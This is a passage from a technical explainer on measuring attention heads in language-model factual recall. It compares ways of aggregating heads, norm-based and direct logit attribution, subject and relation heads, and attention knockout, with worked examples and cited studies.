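A plotted curve usually combines many prompts and many heads, and the order of these two steps matters when the heads are combined by taking their maximum. Suppose a layer has two heads and we test it on two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maximum of the column | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

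Taking the maximum over heads for each prompt and then averaging over the prompts gives 0.9, while averaging each head over the prompts and then taking the maximum gives 0.5. The first result is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal only if one head has or ties for the highest value on every prompt. For the sum, both orders give 1.0.

The average of maxima shows whether every prompt has some head that attends strongly to the subject, while the maximum of averages shows whether the same head does so across prompts. A large gap between them means either that different heads attend most to the subject on different prompts or that the values are noisy. In the noise example with 32 heads, the average of maxima stays at 0.20 regardless of the number of prompts. With 100 independent prompts, each head's average is close to 0.05, and the largest of these averages is only about 0.06.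 The maximum of averages is therefore safer for finding a head that consistently attends to the subject.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) found that real models switch between the heads that retrieve information from a text as they generate an answer. The heads' scores fluctuated considerably from one generated token to the next, and the heads active at a given token often differed from those that ranked highest overall.

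Closer to factual recall, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies prompts in which the answer depends on a year. The analysis starts from the attention each head gives the last subject token and divides it by the layer's total:

$$p_h = \frac{\alpha_h}{\sum_{h'} \alpha_{h'}}$$

This removes differences in how much attention the layer gives the subject and keeps only how the heads divide it. The paper then compares prompts with different relations using the total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. The distance is 0 if the shares are the same and 1 if no head attends to the subject in both prompts. In the two-head example above, it is 0.8, although both prompts have the same maximum and sum. The paper reports that changing the relation shifts attention to the subject from some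 heads to others.

Averaging over prompts about sports, capitals and mother tongues may make a layer look mediocre even if it has several heads that each specialise in one relation. It seems best to average each head over the prompts for one relation, take the maximum across the layer's heads, and then combine the relations. However, a head shouldn't get a general label because it scores highest on one relation. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 on broad text and found that their behaviour rarely matched what a narrow task suggested. One head known for measuring the width of lines also attended between the two tokens of years such as 1776 and between the pieces of long words. On prompts with long names, a head like that could look like a subject specialist.

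### Between the maximum and the sum

The most informative display is a heat map with layers on one axis, heads on the other, and colour for subject attention. For Qwen3 8B, the map has 36 × 32 = 1,152 cells and shows either one prompt or an average over several. A specialist appears as one bright cell, and a layer like B as a faint row. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so sorting each row by attention makes the pattern easier to see, though it hides which head is which. Popovič and Färber instead plot layers against tokens, average over the heads, and leave the first token, the usual attention sink, out of the colour scale.

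Averaging the top $k$ heads is a compromise between the maximum ($k = 1$) and the average ($k = H$). In the table of four layers, the average of the top two heads distinguishes layers A and C, which have the same maximum. Research on text retrieval suggests that $k$ should be small. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) reports that accuracy in ranking passages peaked with at most ten heads and declined as more were added. In *HeadMem* (2026), which also measures attention from the last token of the prompt, voting across all heads gave scores of 0.341 and 0.223 in two tests, compared with 0.629 and 0.600 for the top 16 heads.

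Both papers pick their heads from the whole model, and 10 or 16 heads in a model with 32 layers is at most one for every two layers on average. Averaging the top four heads in each layer would therefore include many that have nothing to do with the task. Choosing the heads once, from all layers, on separate prompts can avoid this. The choice can be fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated theirs on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two of the resulting lists of 64 heads had at least 50 in common. But the choice also depends on the criterion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 heads that attended most to relevant passages and the 32 that copied most often had only 8 in common.

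Counting the heads above a threshold directly measures how many take part. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) applies this method to heads that copy from the prompt. About 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, meaning they copied more than a tenth of the requested tokens, and 45% to 73% scored zero. These proportions were similar across models with very different numbers of heads, which raw counts would have obscured.

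The threshold is arbitrary, and a small change in it can greatly alter the count. Layer B, for example, has eight heads above 0.19 and none above 0.21. Some heads also exceed the threshold by chance. In the exponential noise example, each head has a 13.5% probability of exceeding 0.1, so a layer of 32 would have about four such heads. At 0.3, the expected number is below 0.1. The control phrase can also help set the threshold, for instance at the value that only 1% of heads exceed for that phrase.

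The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the heads share the attention to the subject. With the values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{H} i\, x_i}{H \sum_{i=1}^{H} x_i} - \frac{H+1}{H}$$

To detect made-up answers, *MAGIC* (2026) applies this formula to the attention weights within single heads of models that read medical images. If $x_i$ are instead the sorted values of subject attention across a layer's heads, the formula gives 0 for layer B and 0.73 for layer A. With eight heads, the largest possible value is 0.875, which occurs when one head has all the subject attention.

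The Gini coefficient is the same for layers A and D, although D gives the subject only a tenth as much attention. Noise alone also produces a coefficient above zero. For $H$ heads with independent exponential values, the expected coefficient is $(H-1)/2H$, which is 0.44 for 8 heads and 0.48 for 32, so layer C's 0.48 would look like chance despite its four strong heads. It makes sense to report the coefficient only alongside a measure of how much attention the subject receives.

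A simpler index is the sum divided by the maximum, which gives 1.2 for layer A, 8 for B and 4.1 for C. It is roughly the number of heads that attend to the subject, and readers can calculate it if a paper reports both statistics.

The weight given to each head can also be learned. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) estimated how much each earlier token influenced a model's output, using a weighted sum over all heads with one coefficient per head. For each of 2,000 training examples, they removed a random half of the tokens in 32 separate trials and measured how the probability of the output changed. They then fitted the coefficients to predict these changes. The learned sum was consistently more accurate than a plain average, which did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini.

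In one example, a question about the length of a field goal, the plain average was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token, while an individual head in layer 19 attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer. Fitted coefficients take more work to obtain, and they make the measure a prediction of influence rather than a description of where the heads attend.

### The maximum over heads in a copying task

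In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a plot of the maximum with an experiment on every head. They asked Qwen3-8B-Base to repeat a name contained in the prompt, using 100 names and five wordings. One wording lists "apple", "mouse", a name and "flute", and asks which item is a person's name.

They then prevented the other words of the prompt from attending to the name. The prediction position could still attend to the name and to those words. With two of the five wordings, the model often gave a wrong name or none. For example, when asked to find the person in the list with "Nobel", it answered "Mouse".

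To find out why, they took the largest attention weight from the prediction position across the heads of each layer and plotted its average change over the examples. For the two wordings with many errors, the maximum for the name fell sharply in the late layers. For the other three, it changed little or not at all. They then restored each head's attention weight from the prediction position to the name, using its value before the intervention. Almost all the answers became correct again, counting those that gave another form of the person's name.

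This is good evidence that the lost attention caused the errors. It doesn't show that the heads with the largest weights were responsible, because the restoration covered every head. The plot could also understate the loss of attention in some layers. If one head falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while another stays at 0.7, the maximum falls by only 0.1. Restoring just the top head in each layer, and then the top two, would show how many heads the model needs.

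The task is to copy a name from the prompt, which doesn't require the model to recall any fact about the person. So the late layers that stand out here, and in the study's separate tests of groups of layers, may not be the ones that extract "France" from "The Eiffel Tower".

### Which statistics to report

A paper on subject attention should report at least the maximum and the average across heads for each layer, and plot both for the control phrase. The average is better than the sum because it can be compared across models with different numbers of heads. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) use the average in *How do language models learn facts?* to follow attention to names during training. If the paper also states the number of heads, readers can convert the average into the sum and estimate how far chance could have raised the maximum.

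If the maximum peaks in a layer but the average does not, this suggests that one or a few heads attend strongly to the subject. The paper should name those heads and give the share of prompts on which each has the highest value. A peak in the average alone suggests that many heads attend moderately, and counting the heads above a threshold can confirm this. If both curves peak in the same layer, dividing the sum by the maximum gives a first estimate of how many heads are involved. The caption should state whether the maximum was taken before or after averaging over prompts. The full heat map belongs in an appendix, so that readers can check for patterns that the chosen statistic doesn't show.

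## Measuring what heads write instead of where they look

An attention weight only scales the vector that a head computes from a token. Two heads with equal weights therefore count equally in the head maximum, sum and average, even if one writes a long vector that makes the model more likely to predict "France" and the other writes almost nothing.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of how little attention weights may reveal. It studies instructions not to use a certain word, which language models sometimes break. On the prompts that pushed the model hardest towards the word, the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 when the model broke the instruction and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper treats the weights as a routing signal that doesn't directly show how a model uses information. That reading is reasonable, but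 these figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide a difference confined to a few heads.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over what attention weights can explain began with networks simpler than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly tested classifiers that encoded a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the words in both directions. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the resulting vectors, and the network made its prediction from that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

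Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the sensitivity of the prediction to that word was 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation with the effect of deleting the word was about 0.30. They also searched for very different weights that left the prediction unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the network's own weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both.

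Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from substitute weights. They pointed out that a network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so weights inserted by hand do not belong to any trained model. Such weights are also easy to find, because the classifier reduces a film review, which averages 179 tokens, to a single number. Another set of weights shows at most that attention is not the only explanation.

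They also checked whether the classifiers needed attention. With equal weights on every word, the score on a news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so results on that task can't settle the dispute. On hospital records of possible diabetes patients, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then tried different weights in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.753 with weights from the BiLSTM classifier, and only 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere while making similar predictions. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the weights from the model trained to attend elsewhere worked as well as the BiLSTM's (0.932 and 0.931).

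None of these experiments used a transformer, but one of Jain and Wallace's comparisons probably applies to transformers too. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes every word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A BiLSTM's vector for "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words, so attention to that vector is partly attention to those words. The same is true of the vector at "Tower" after a few transformer layers.

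Researchers can also ask what each source token contributes to a head's output, which is a more precise question than whether attention explains a prediction. The output is a sum over source tokens, so anyone with the model's weights can calculate the exact vector each token adds.

### The length of a head contribution

For one head and one subject token $j$, the head contribution to the prediction position $n$ is

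$$c_j^{l,h} = \alpha_{n,j}^{l,h}\; x_j^{l-1}\, W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}$$

This is one term of the sum that defines the head's output. (In practice, one has to normalise $x_j$ as the model does and include any biases.) The simplest way to turn the vector into a number is to take its length, $\lVert c_j^{l,h} \rVert$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and called it norm-based analysis, since "norm" is the mathematical term for length.

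Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older transformer in which tokens can attend in both directions. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put large weights on the separator, the marker between two passages, although changing those weights hardly affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors the heads made from the separator were short. The correlation between the weight on the separator and the length of its vector before weighting was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The effect was weaker for the opening marker and punctuation, and for ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

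Even for ordinary words, an attention weight is an imprecise guide to the length of the vector a token contributes. In a typical BERT head, the length of the vector before weighting varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head, it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so one token could contribute a vector about 13 times as long as another token with the same weight.

Some of this variation followed word frequency. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while their attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). If GPT-type models behave the same way, attention weights understate how much a rare name contributes compared with words like "is" and "the". Kobayashi and colleagues studied only BERT and a translation model, so this would need checking in each model.

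The length of a vector measures how much a head writes, but a long vector may still have nothing to do with the answer, so what the head writes has to be measured separately. In the translation model, the goal was to find the German word that corresponded to the English word about to be produced. The layer with the longest contributions had an error rate of 83.0%, compared with an average of 62.9% over all layers. Its heads mostly drew on the German word that matched the English word the model had just read.

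### Adding the contributions of a layer

Suppose a layer has three heads, the subject is a single token, and vectors have two numbers instead of thousands. The heads give the subject attention weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The last two columns of the table show how far each contribution points towards two possible next tokens, "iron" in direction (1, 0) and "France" in direction (0, 1).

| | Weight | Contribution | Length | Towards "iron" | Towards "France" |
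|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.6 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.6 | (−3, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Head 3 | 0.1 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Added together | 1.3 | (0, 2) | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Heads 1 and 2 cancel exactly, so everything the layer adds from the subject comes from head 3, which has the lowest weight. Head 3 can contribute this despite its low weight because its vector has a length of 20 before weighting, compared with 5 for each of the other two.

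The head maximum is 0.6, and it comes from a head whose contribution cancels with another head's. The head sum is 1.3, and head 3 contributes less than a tenth of it. Adding the lengths takes head 3's long vector into account but still gives 8, mostly from the two heads that cancel. The vector sum is (0, 2), which has length 2.

Only the vector sum corresponds to something the model computes. The attention term $a_n^l$ of the residual stream is the sum of all head contributions from all source tokens. The part that comes from the subject is the summed contribution

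$$C^l = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in S} c_j^{l,h}$$

Later layers receive this vector as part of the stream, without a record of what each head contributed. To plot it over the layers, one can take its length $\lVert C^l \rVert$ for each prompt and average the lengths. Averaging the vectors first would be a mistake, because a vector that favours "France" on one prompt may cancel one that favours "Peru" on another. Dividing by the length of the stream in that layer also helps, because a vector of length 2 has less effect on a stream of length 200 than on one of length 20.

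The length of the sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths, and the two are equal only when all the vectors point the same way. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.25 in the example. A low ratio doesn't prove that the vectors cancel, however. If 32 heads write vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, nothing cancels, but the ratio is still $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18. Unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are usually nearly at right angles, so 32 heads that write unrelated information should give a ratio of roughly this size.

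Heads that cancel each other may also matter to the model's output. Removing head 1 would change the sum from (0, 2) to (−3, 2), which lowers the score of "iron". Chughtai and colleagues describe how a model could benefit from this. Suppose one head raises answer A by 1 and answer B by 2 and lowers answer C by 2, while another raises A by 1 and C by 2 and lowers B by 2. When both are active, B and C cancel and A wins. When only one is active, B or C wins, so two heads can produce three answers. Chughtai and colleagues initially hoped to find real cases, but concluded that the models did not pass enough information about the relation for this to be the main mechanism of recall.

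The translation experiment of Kobayashi and colleagues directly compares the sum of the heads' weights with the length of their vector sum. They matched each English word the model had just read with the German word that scored highest in a given layer, then checked the pairs against a human alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using the summed weights and 25.0% using the length of the vector sum. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. The vector sum did better in both cases, but the best-layer rate for weights had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across training runs. The choice of layer affected the error rate more than the choice of measure.

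### From the summed contribution to the score of an answer

The columns for "iron" and "France" in the table are examples of direct logit attribution. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector in the unembedding matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is too. For a candidate answer $y$ with unembedding vector $u_y$, the share that comes from subject token $j$ through one head is

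$$D_j^{l,h}(y) = \frac{1}{s}\; c_j^{l,h} \cdot u_y$$

where $s$ stands for the normalisation that the model applies just before unembedding. The size of $s$ depends on the whole stream, so this step is not strictly additive, but researchers usually record $s$ in the original run and treat it as fixed. Unlike a length, the result can be negative. Summing it over the subject tokens and all the heads of a layer gives the same number as applying the formula to the summed contribution $C^l$.

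A logit means little on its own, because adding 5 to every token's logit would leave all probabilities unchanged. A head that raises "France" by 5 may be raising every other token by the same amount. Chughtai and colleagues therefore subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. One can also compare two specific tokens. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) examine how GPT-2 small continues "A report about the Impressionists". The model gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1, which they split by layer and source token. Most of the difference came from "report", the word the verb must agree with. For the running prompt, comparing "France" with "Peru" would show what the subject contributes to choosing the right country, and comparing "France" with "Paris" would show what makes the answer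 a country rather than a city.

In later layers, the vector at each position also carries information from other tokens, and Ferrando and colleagues correct for this. In their example, the vectors at two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word. If the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, its share is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits. To estimate these fractions, they track how much each position receives from the others in every layer. On grammar tests, their attributions identified the decisive words better than methods based on gradients or deletion, with or without this correction. The correction helped most when the decisive word was far from the prediction.

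Much of the mixing between tokens doesn't distort measurements of subject attention. If the vector at "Tower" contains information from "Eiffel", summing over the subject tokens still attributes that information to the subject. Correcting for mixing matters more when subject information has moved to "country" before a head reads it, or when the relation comes first and the subject's vector already contains information about it.

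Direct logit attribution measures only what a head contributes straight to the output, which is a serious limitation. If a head writes "this is a landmark in Paris" and a later MLP uses that to produce "France", the method gives the credit to the MLP and little or none to the head.

### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Chughtai and colleagues applied direct logit attribution by source token to factual recall, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. For each head, they calculated how much the subject tokens and the relation tokens each contributed to the correct answer's logit, and averaged both contributions over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation tokens, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

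The definition doesn't use attention weights, so it allows an independent check on them, and the two mostly agreed. The leading subject heads attended mainly to the subject, relation heads to the relation, and mixed heads to both. Attention was less informative about whether a head was useful for a given question. One subject head in layer 22 gave the name Michael Jordan a very high weight whether the question was about his sport, his country or his language. Another, in layer 17, attended more to the subject when the requested answer was a country or a city, but only a handful of such cases were found.

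Their Eiffel Tower results show what splitting by source token adds. The table gives the logits that two mixed heads contribute to "France" and "Paris" on the running prompt.

| Head | Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 22 | France | 1.18 | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| | Paris | 1.08 | 0.35 | 1.43 |
| Layer 26, head 8 | France | 1.82 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| | Paris | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.04 |

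Together, the two heads contribute 3.49 to "France" and 3.47 to "Paris". Both extract facts about the tower, but neither does much to make the answer a country, and the head in layer 26 contributes more to "Paris" than to "France". On this prompt, that head's subject share for "France" is about 21 times its relation share, which would make it a subject head by the tenfold rule. It counts as mixed only because the rule uses an average over prompts. With the Taj Mahal as the subject, the same head contributed very little, and its top token was "Paris".

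Other components determine the final answer. The strongest relation head on the running prompt promoted words such as "territory" and "countries" and the names of many countries, with "France" in eleventh place. The summed output of the MLPs at the last position also promoted countries, but most strongly places like Niger and Georgia. The model finally ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Of these, only "France" gained from both sources, since "Belgium" fits only the relation and "Paris" fits only the tower.

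Chughtai and colleagues call this summing of partial contributions the additive motif, and illustrate it with a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although no single component tests for divisibility by 6.

Over their whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs at the last position 30%, not counting components that lowered the logit. All four groups mattered for the prediction. For the country prompts, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.51. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the loss by 250%, and removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised it by 710%.

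These figures limit what any curve of subject attention can show, because even a perfect measure of what the heads write from the subject would cover only the 18% from subject heads and part of the 27% from mixed heads. The rest reaches the answer in other ways. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from 106 prompts and one main model. Chughtai and colleagues also found all three kinds of heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but they describe the tenfold boundary as somewhat arbitrary and the mixed category as fuzzy.

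### How closely weights follow written content

In some heads, the attention weight is a good guide to what the head writes. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* measures how strongly a head writes a country's name by the dot product between the head's output and the name's unembedding vector. In two heads of GPT-2 small, head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10, this measure has correlations of 0.77 and 0.90 with attention to the name, so differences in attention account for about 59% and 81% of its variation. The prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", combine 15 wordings with 15 countries.

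Such correlations are partly built in, because a contribution is the attention weight multiplied by a transformed vector. If a head transforms every country's name in much the same way, its output has to rise and fall with the weight. The result supports comparing one head's attention across similar prompts, but not comparing different heads. These two heads were also selected because they had the largest positive effect on the correct answer.

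The dot products also measure how strongly the heads write "France", but the answer to the prompt is "Paris". The head in layer 9 does part of the conversion from country to capital. When the researchers applied its value and output matrices to a country's vector, the correct capital was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The head in layer 10 cannot do this and mostly passes on the country's name, which a later MLP turns into the capital. Direct logit attribution for "Paris" would therefore understate its role, although measuring its attention weight or the length of its contribution would still detect it.

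In this study, the researchers measured the length of every head's output, but length did not distinguish the relevant heads from the rest. The outputs of all heads enter the residual stream with equal weight. They propose that the MLP that follows selects the relevant outputs by amplifying some and erasing others.

To test this, they approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of the head outputs in its layer, the incoming stream and a constant vector. In layer 9, the coefficient was 0.08 for head 8, a slight amplification, and −0.64 for head 11, so the MLP removed almost two thirds of what that head had written. Replacing all the MLPs with these approximations changed the model's output distribution only slightly. A summed contribution measured right after attention may therefore include material that the MLP then removes. Measuring the stream again after the MLP would show how much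 remains.

### What a classifier can read from the contributions

Popovič and Färber offer some evidence on how much information is lost when the contributions of a layer's heads are added together. Their classifiers use head contributions at the position just before the model names the object to identify the relation in a sentence, such as "child" for an actor and his son. In each trial, the classifier chose among five relations after seeing five examples of each, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

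| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last subject token, summed over the heads of each layer | 59.85% |
| Last subject token, each head separately | 64.59% |
| All tokens, attention output without a split by head | 86.79% |
| All tokens, each head separately | 91.09% |

Keeping the heads separate improved accuracy by 4.7 points for the subject token. In the three other models, two smaller Llamas and Qwen3 4B, the gain was between 5.0 and 5.7 points. Part of the gain may come from the method, because the classifier used the 3,000 most promising numbers for each relation, and keeping the heads separate gave it 32 times as many to choose from in this model. Looking only at the subject token had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by about 27 points whether or not the heads were separate.

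These results bear on subject attention only indirectly. The classifier identifies the relation, which the model has already seen in the prompt, whereas factual recall means producing the object. A contribution could contain everything the model needs to output "France" and still give the classifier little information about whether the prompt calls for a country or a material. A classifier can also use information that the model ignores, and Popovič and Färber note that their attributions explain the classifier's decisions rather than the model's. The results do suggest plotting individual heads beside the summed contribution, since summing the heads discards some information that a simple classifier can use.

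### Ranking heads by their effect on the answer

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, turn direct logit attribution into a method for finding heads. They use long texts that contain one relevant sentence, with questions that require the model to understand the sentence instead of copying from it. For each head and each source position $j$, they calculate

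$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \; u_y \cdot (v_j W_O)$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector and $y$ is the correct answer token. This is the attribution formula from above without the final normalisation. They then add up $\phi_j$ over the relevant sentence $R$ and subtract what a stretch of the same length contributes on average in the remaining $N - |R|$ tokens:

$$\Phi = \sum_{j \in R} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{|R|}{N-|R|} \sum_{j \notin R} \phi_j$$

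A head's score is the average of $\Phi$ over all correct answer tokens in the test. In the paper's illustrative example, the 12 tokens of the relevant sentence contribute 4.7 to the logit of the answer, "Yuki". The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, but only 0.23 per 12 tokens, so $\Phi$ is 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5. The subtraction filters out heads that promote "Yuki" from everywhere in the text.

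Two heads that both attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a text about where Yuki lives illustrate how this measure differs from attention-based scores. One gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but writes almost nothing in the direction of "Yuki". The other gives it only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the answer's logit, so an attention-based score would select the wrong head. An earlier method, which gives heads high scores for attending to the token the model then produces, does even worse on such questions. Its highest score for any head was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on a copying task.

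To check the ranking, Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads by replacing their queries with an average query, so that their attention no longer depended on the content of the prompt. They then measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3 8B, the overlap was 0.401 with all heads intact, 0.321 with the top 5 disabled, and 0.000 with the top 50 disabled. Disabling the 50 heads that scored highest for copying only reduced it to 0.292, and disabling random heads never reduced it below 0.358.

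A further control separates the benefit of measuring what heads write from the benefit of the subtraction by keeping the formula for $\Phi$ but replacing $\phi_j$ with attention weights. Disabling the 50 heads that this version selected left an overlap of 0.148 in Qwen3 8B and 0.346 in Qwen3 32B, compared with 0.000 and 0.077 for the full method. In Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3.1 32B, the two versions performed about equally well. In Gemma 3 27B, the attention version did better, with an overlap of 0.118 after disabling 20 heads, compared with 0.369 for the full method. Attention weights with a fair baseline thus gave much of the method's benefit, and measuring what heads write mainly made the method more reliable across models.

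The method may favour late layers, because it measures only the direct path to the output. In all three Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads were in the last quarter of the layers. Gema and colleagues checked this in Qwen3 8B with a slower test, which transfers one head's output from a run with the relevant sentence to a run without it. The top ten heads in this test were also in late layers, but only two of them were among the top ten by logit contribution. The agreement on depth gives some support to the late-layer result, but the small overlap suggests treating the selected heads as a group rather than assuming that each one is important. For subject attention, a curve based on direct logit attribution could peak later than a curve of $\lVert C^l \rVert$ simply because early contributions pass through more layers before they affect the answer.

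The heads that Gema and colleagues found do not seem to matter for recall from the model's weights. With those heads disabled, the models could still say which country Paris belongs to, add and subtract, and answer 100 popular trivia questions about as well as before. Heads that retrieve a fact from a long text are therefore poor candidates for the heads that extract "France" from "The Eiffel Tower", even if both kinds attend strongly to a name. One could still apply the scoring formula to recall, with the subject tokens as $R$ and "France" as $y$. But in a prompt of eight tokens, the comparison stretch would consist largely of relation tokens, which also promote "France", so a head that draws on both subject and relation could get a low score. Chughtai and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the contributions from subject and relation separate.

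## Testing by intervention whether the attention matters

Attention weights and head contributions are measured on an undisturbed run, so neither shows what the model would have predicted without attending to the subject. A later layer may erase what a head writes, or another head may supply the same information. An intervention tests this directly by blocking attention from the prediction position to "The Eiffel Tower" and checking whether the model still answers "France".

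### How attention knockout works

The usual method is attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues proposed for studying factual recall. The experimenter chooses the position that will lose information (normally the prediction position $n$), the tokens it may no longer attend to (the subject tokens $S$), and a window $W$ of consecutive layers. In each head, the softmax is the step that turns the scaled dot products, or scores, into attention weights. Knockout sets the chosen scores to minus infinity before this step:

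$$s_{n,j}^{l,h} = -\infty \quad \text{for all } j \in S,\; l \in W \text{ and all heads } h$$

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the subject tokens get no weight. Layers outside the window can still attend to them. The experimenter then compares the probability of the answer with its original value:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

If the probability of "France" falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the relative change is −60%. Moving the window through the layers gives a curve of these changes, which can be plotted on top of the curve of subject attention.

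This percentage depends on how confident the model was before blocking. Suppose blocking lowers the logit of "France" by 1 and leaves all other logits unchanged. A probability of 0.95 then falls to 0.87, a drop of 8%, but a probability of 0.20 falls to 0.08, a drop of 58%. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the difference in logits between the right answer and a plausible wrong one instead. A probability near zero can hardly fall any further, so it can hide components that work against the answer. They studied activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another, but the argument also applies to knockout.

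The choice of measure can change which tokens seem to matter. In one test on GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect on probability of restoring them at the middle subject tokens, but only 1.22 times the effect on the logit difference.

### The first results, in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues ran attention knockout on 1,209 queries in GPT-2 XL and 1,199 in GPT-J. They blocked attention in windows of 9 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. Information from the relation therefore seems to reach the prediction position before information from the subject.

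They also checked which part of the name matters by blocking attention to all the subject tokens except one. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually stayed intact if the last subject token remained open. If they blocked that token and left an earlier one open, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This causal evidence is a good reason to plot attention to the last subject token separately.

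These figures partly reflect the effect of blocking attention to the prompt's first token, which substantially reduced the answer's probability whatever the token was. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment, leaving attention to the first token intact, blocking the subject cut the probability by at most 40%, compared with 60% before. The drop from blocking non-subject tokens in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20% to less than 5%.

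Part of the original effect therefore came from disturbing the attention sink. The 40% figure is probably closer to the subject's own contribution, though it may be slightly too low because the model could still attend to the first token of names that open the prompt. The two peaks came in the same order in both versions, and the subject's peak stayed in the same range of layers when the relation came before the subject.

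### Blocking before or after the softmax

The effect of the first token probably depends on whether attention is blocked before or after the softmax. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.6, the word "country" 0.3 and the first token 0.1. Removing the subject's score before the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, because the weights must still add up to 1. Setting the subject's weight to zero after the softmax leaves them at 0.3 and 0.1.

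| | Subject | "country" | First token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Blocked before the softmax | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Blocked after the softmax | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The two versions answer different questions. Let $A$ be the head's subject attention, $v_S$ the average vector it would write from the subject tokens, and $v_R$ the average vector from all other tokens, both weighted by attention. The head's normal output is $A v_S + (1-A) v_R$. Blocking after the softmax removes $A v_S$, which is exactly the head contribution of the subject. Blocking before the softmax leaves $v_R$ as the output, so the head loses

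$$A\,(v_S - v_R)$$

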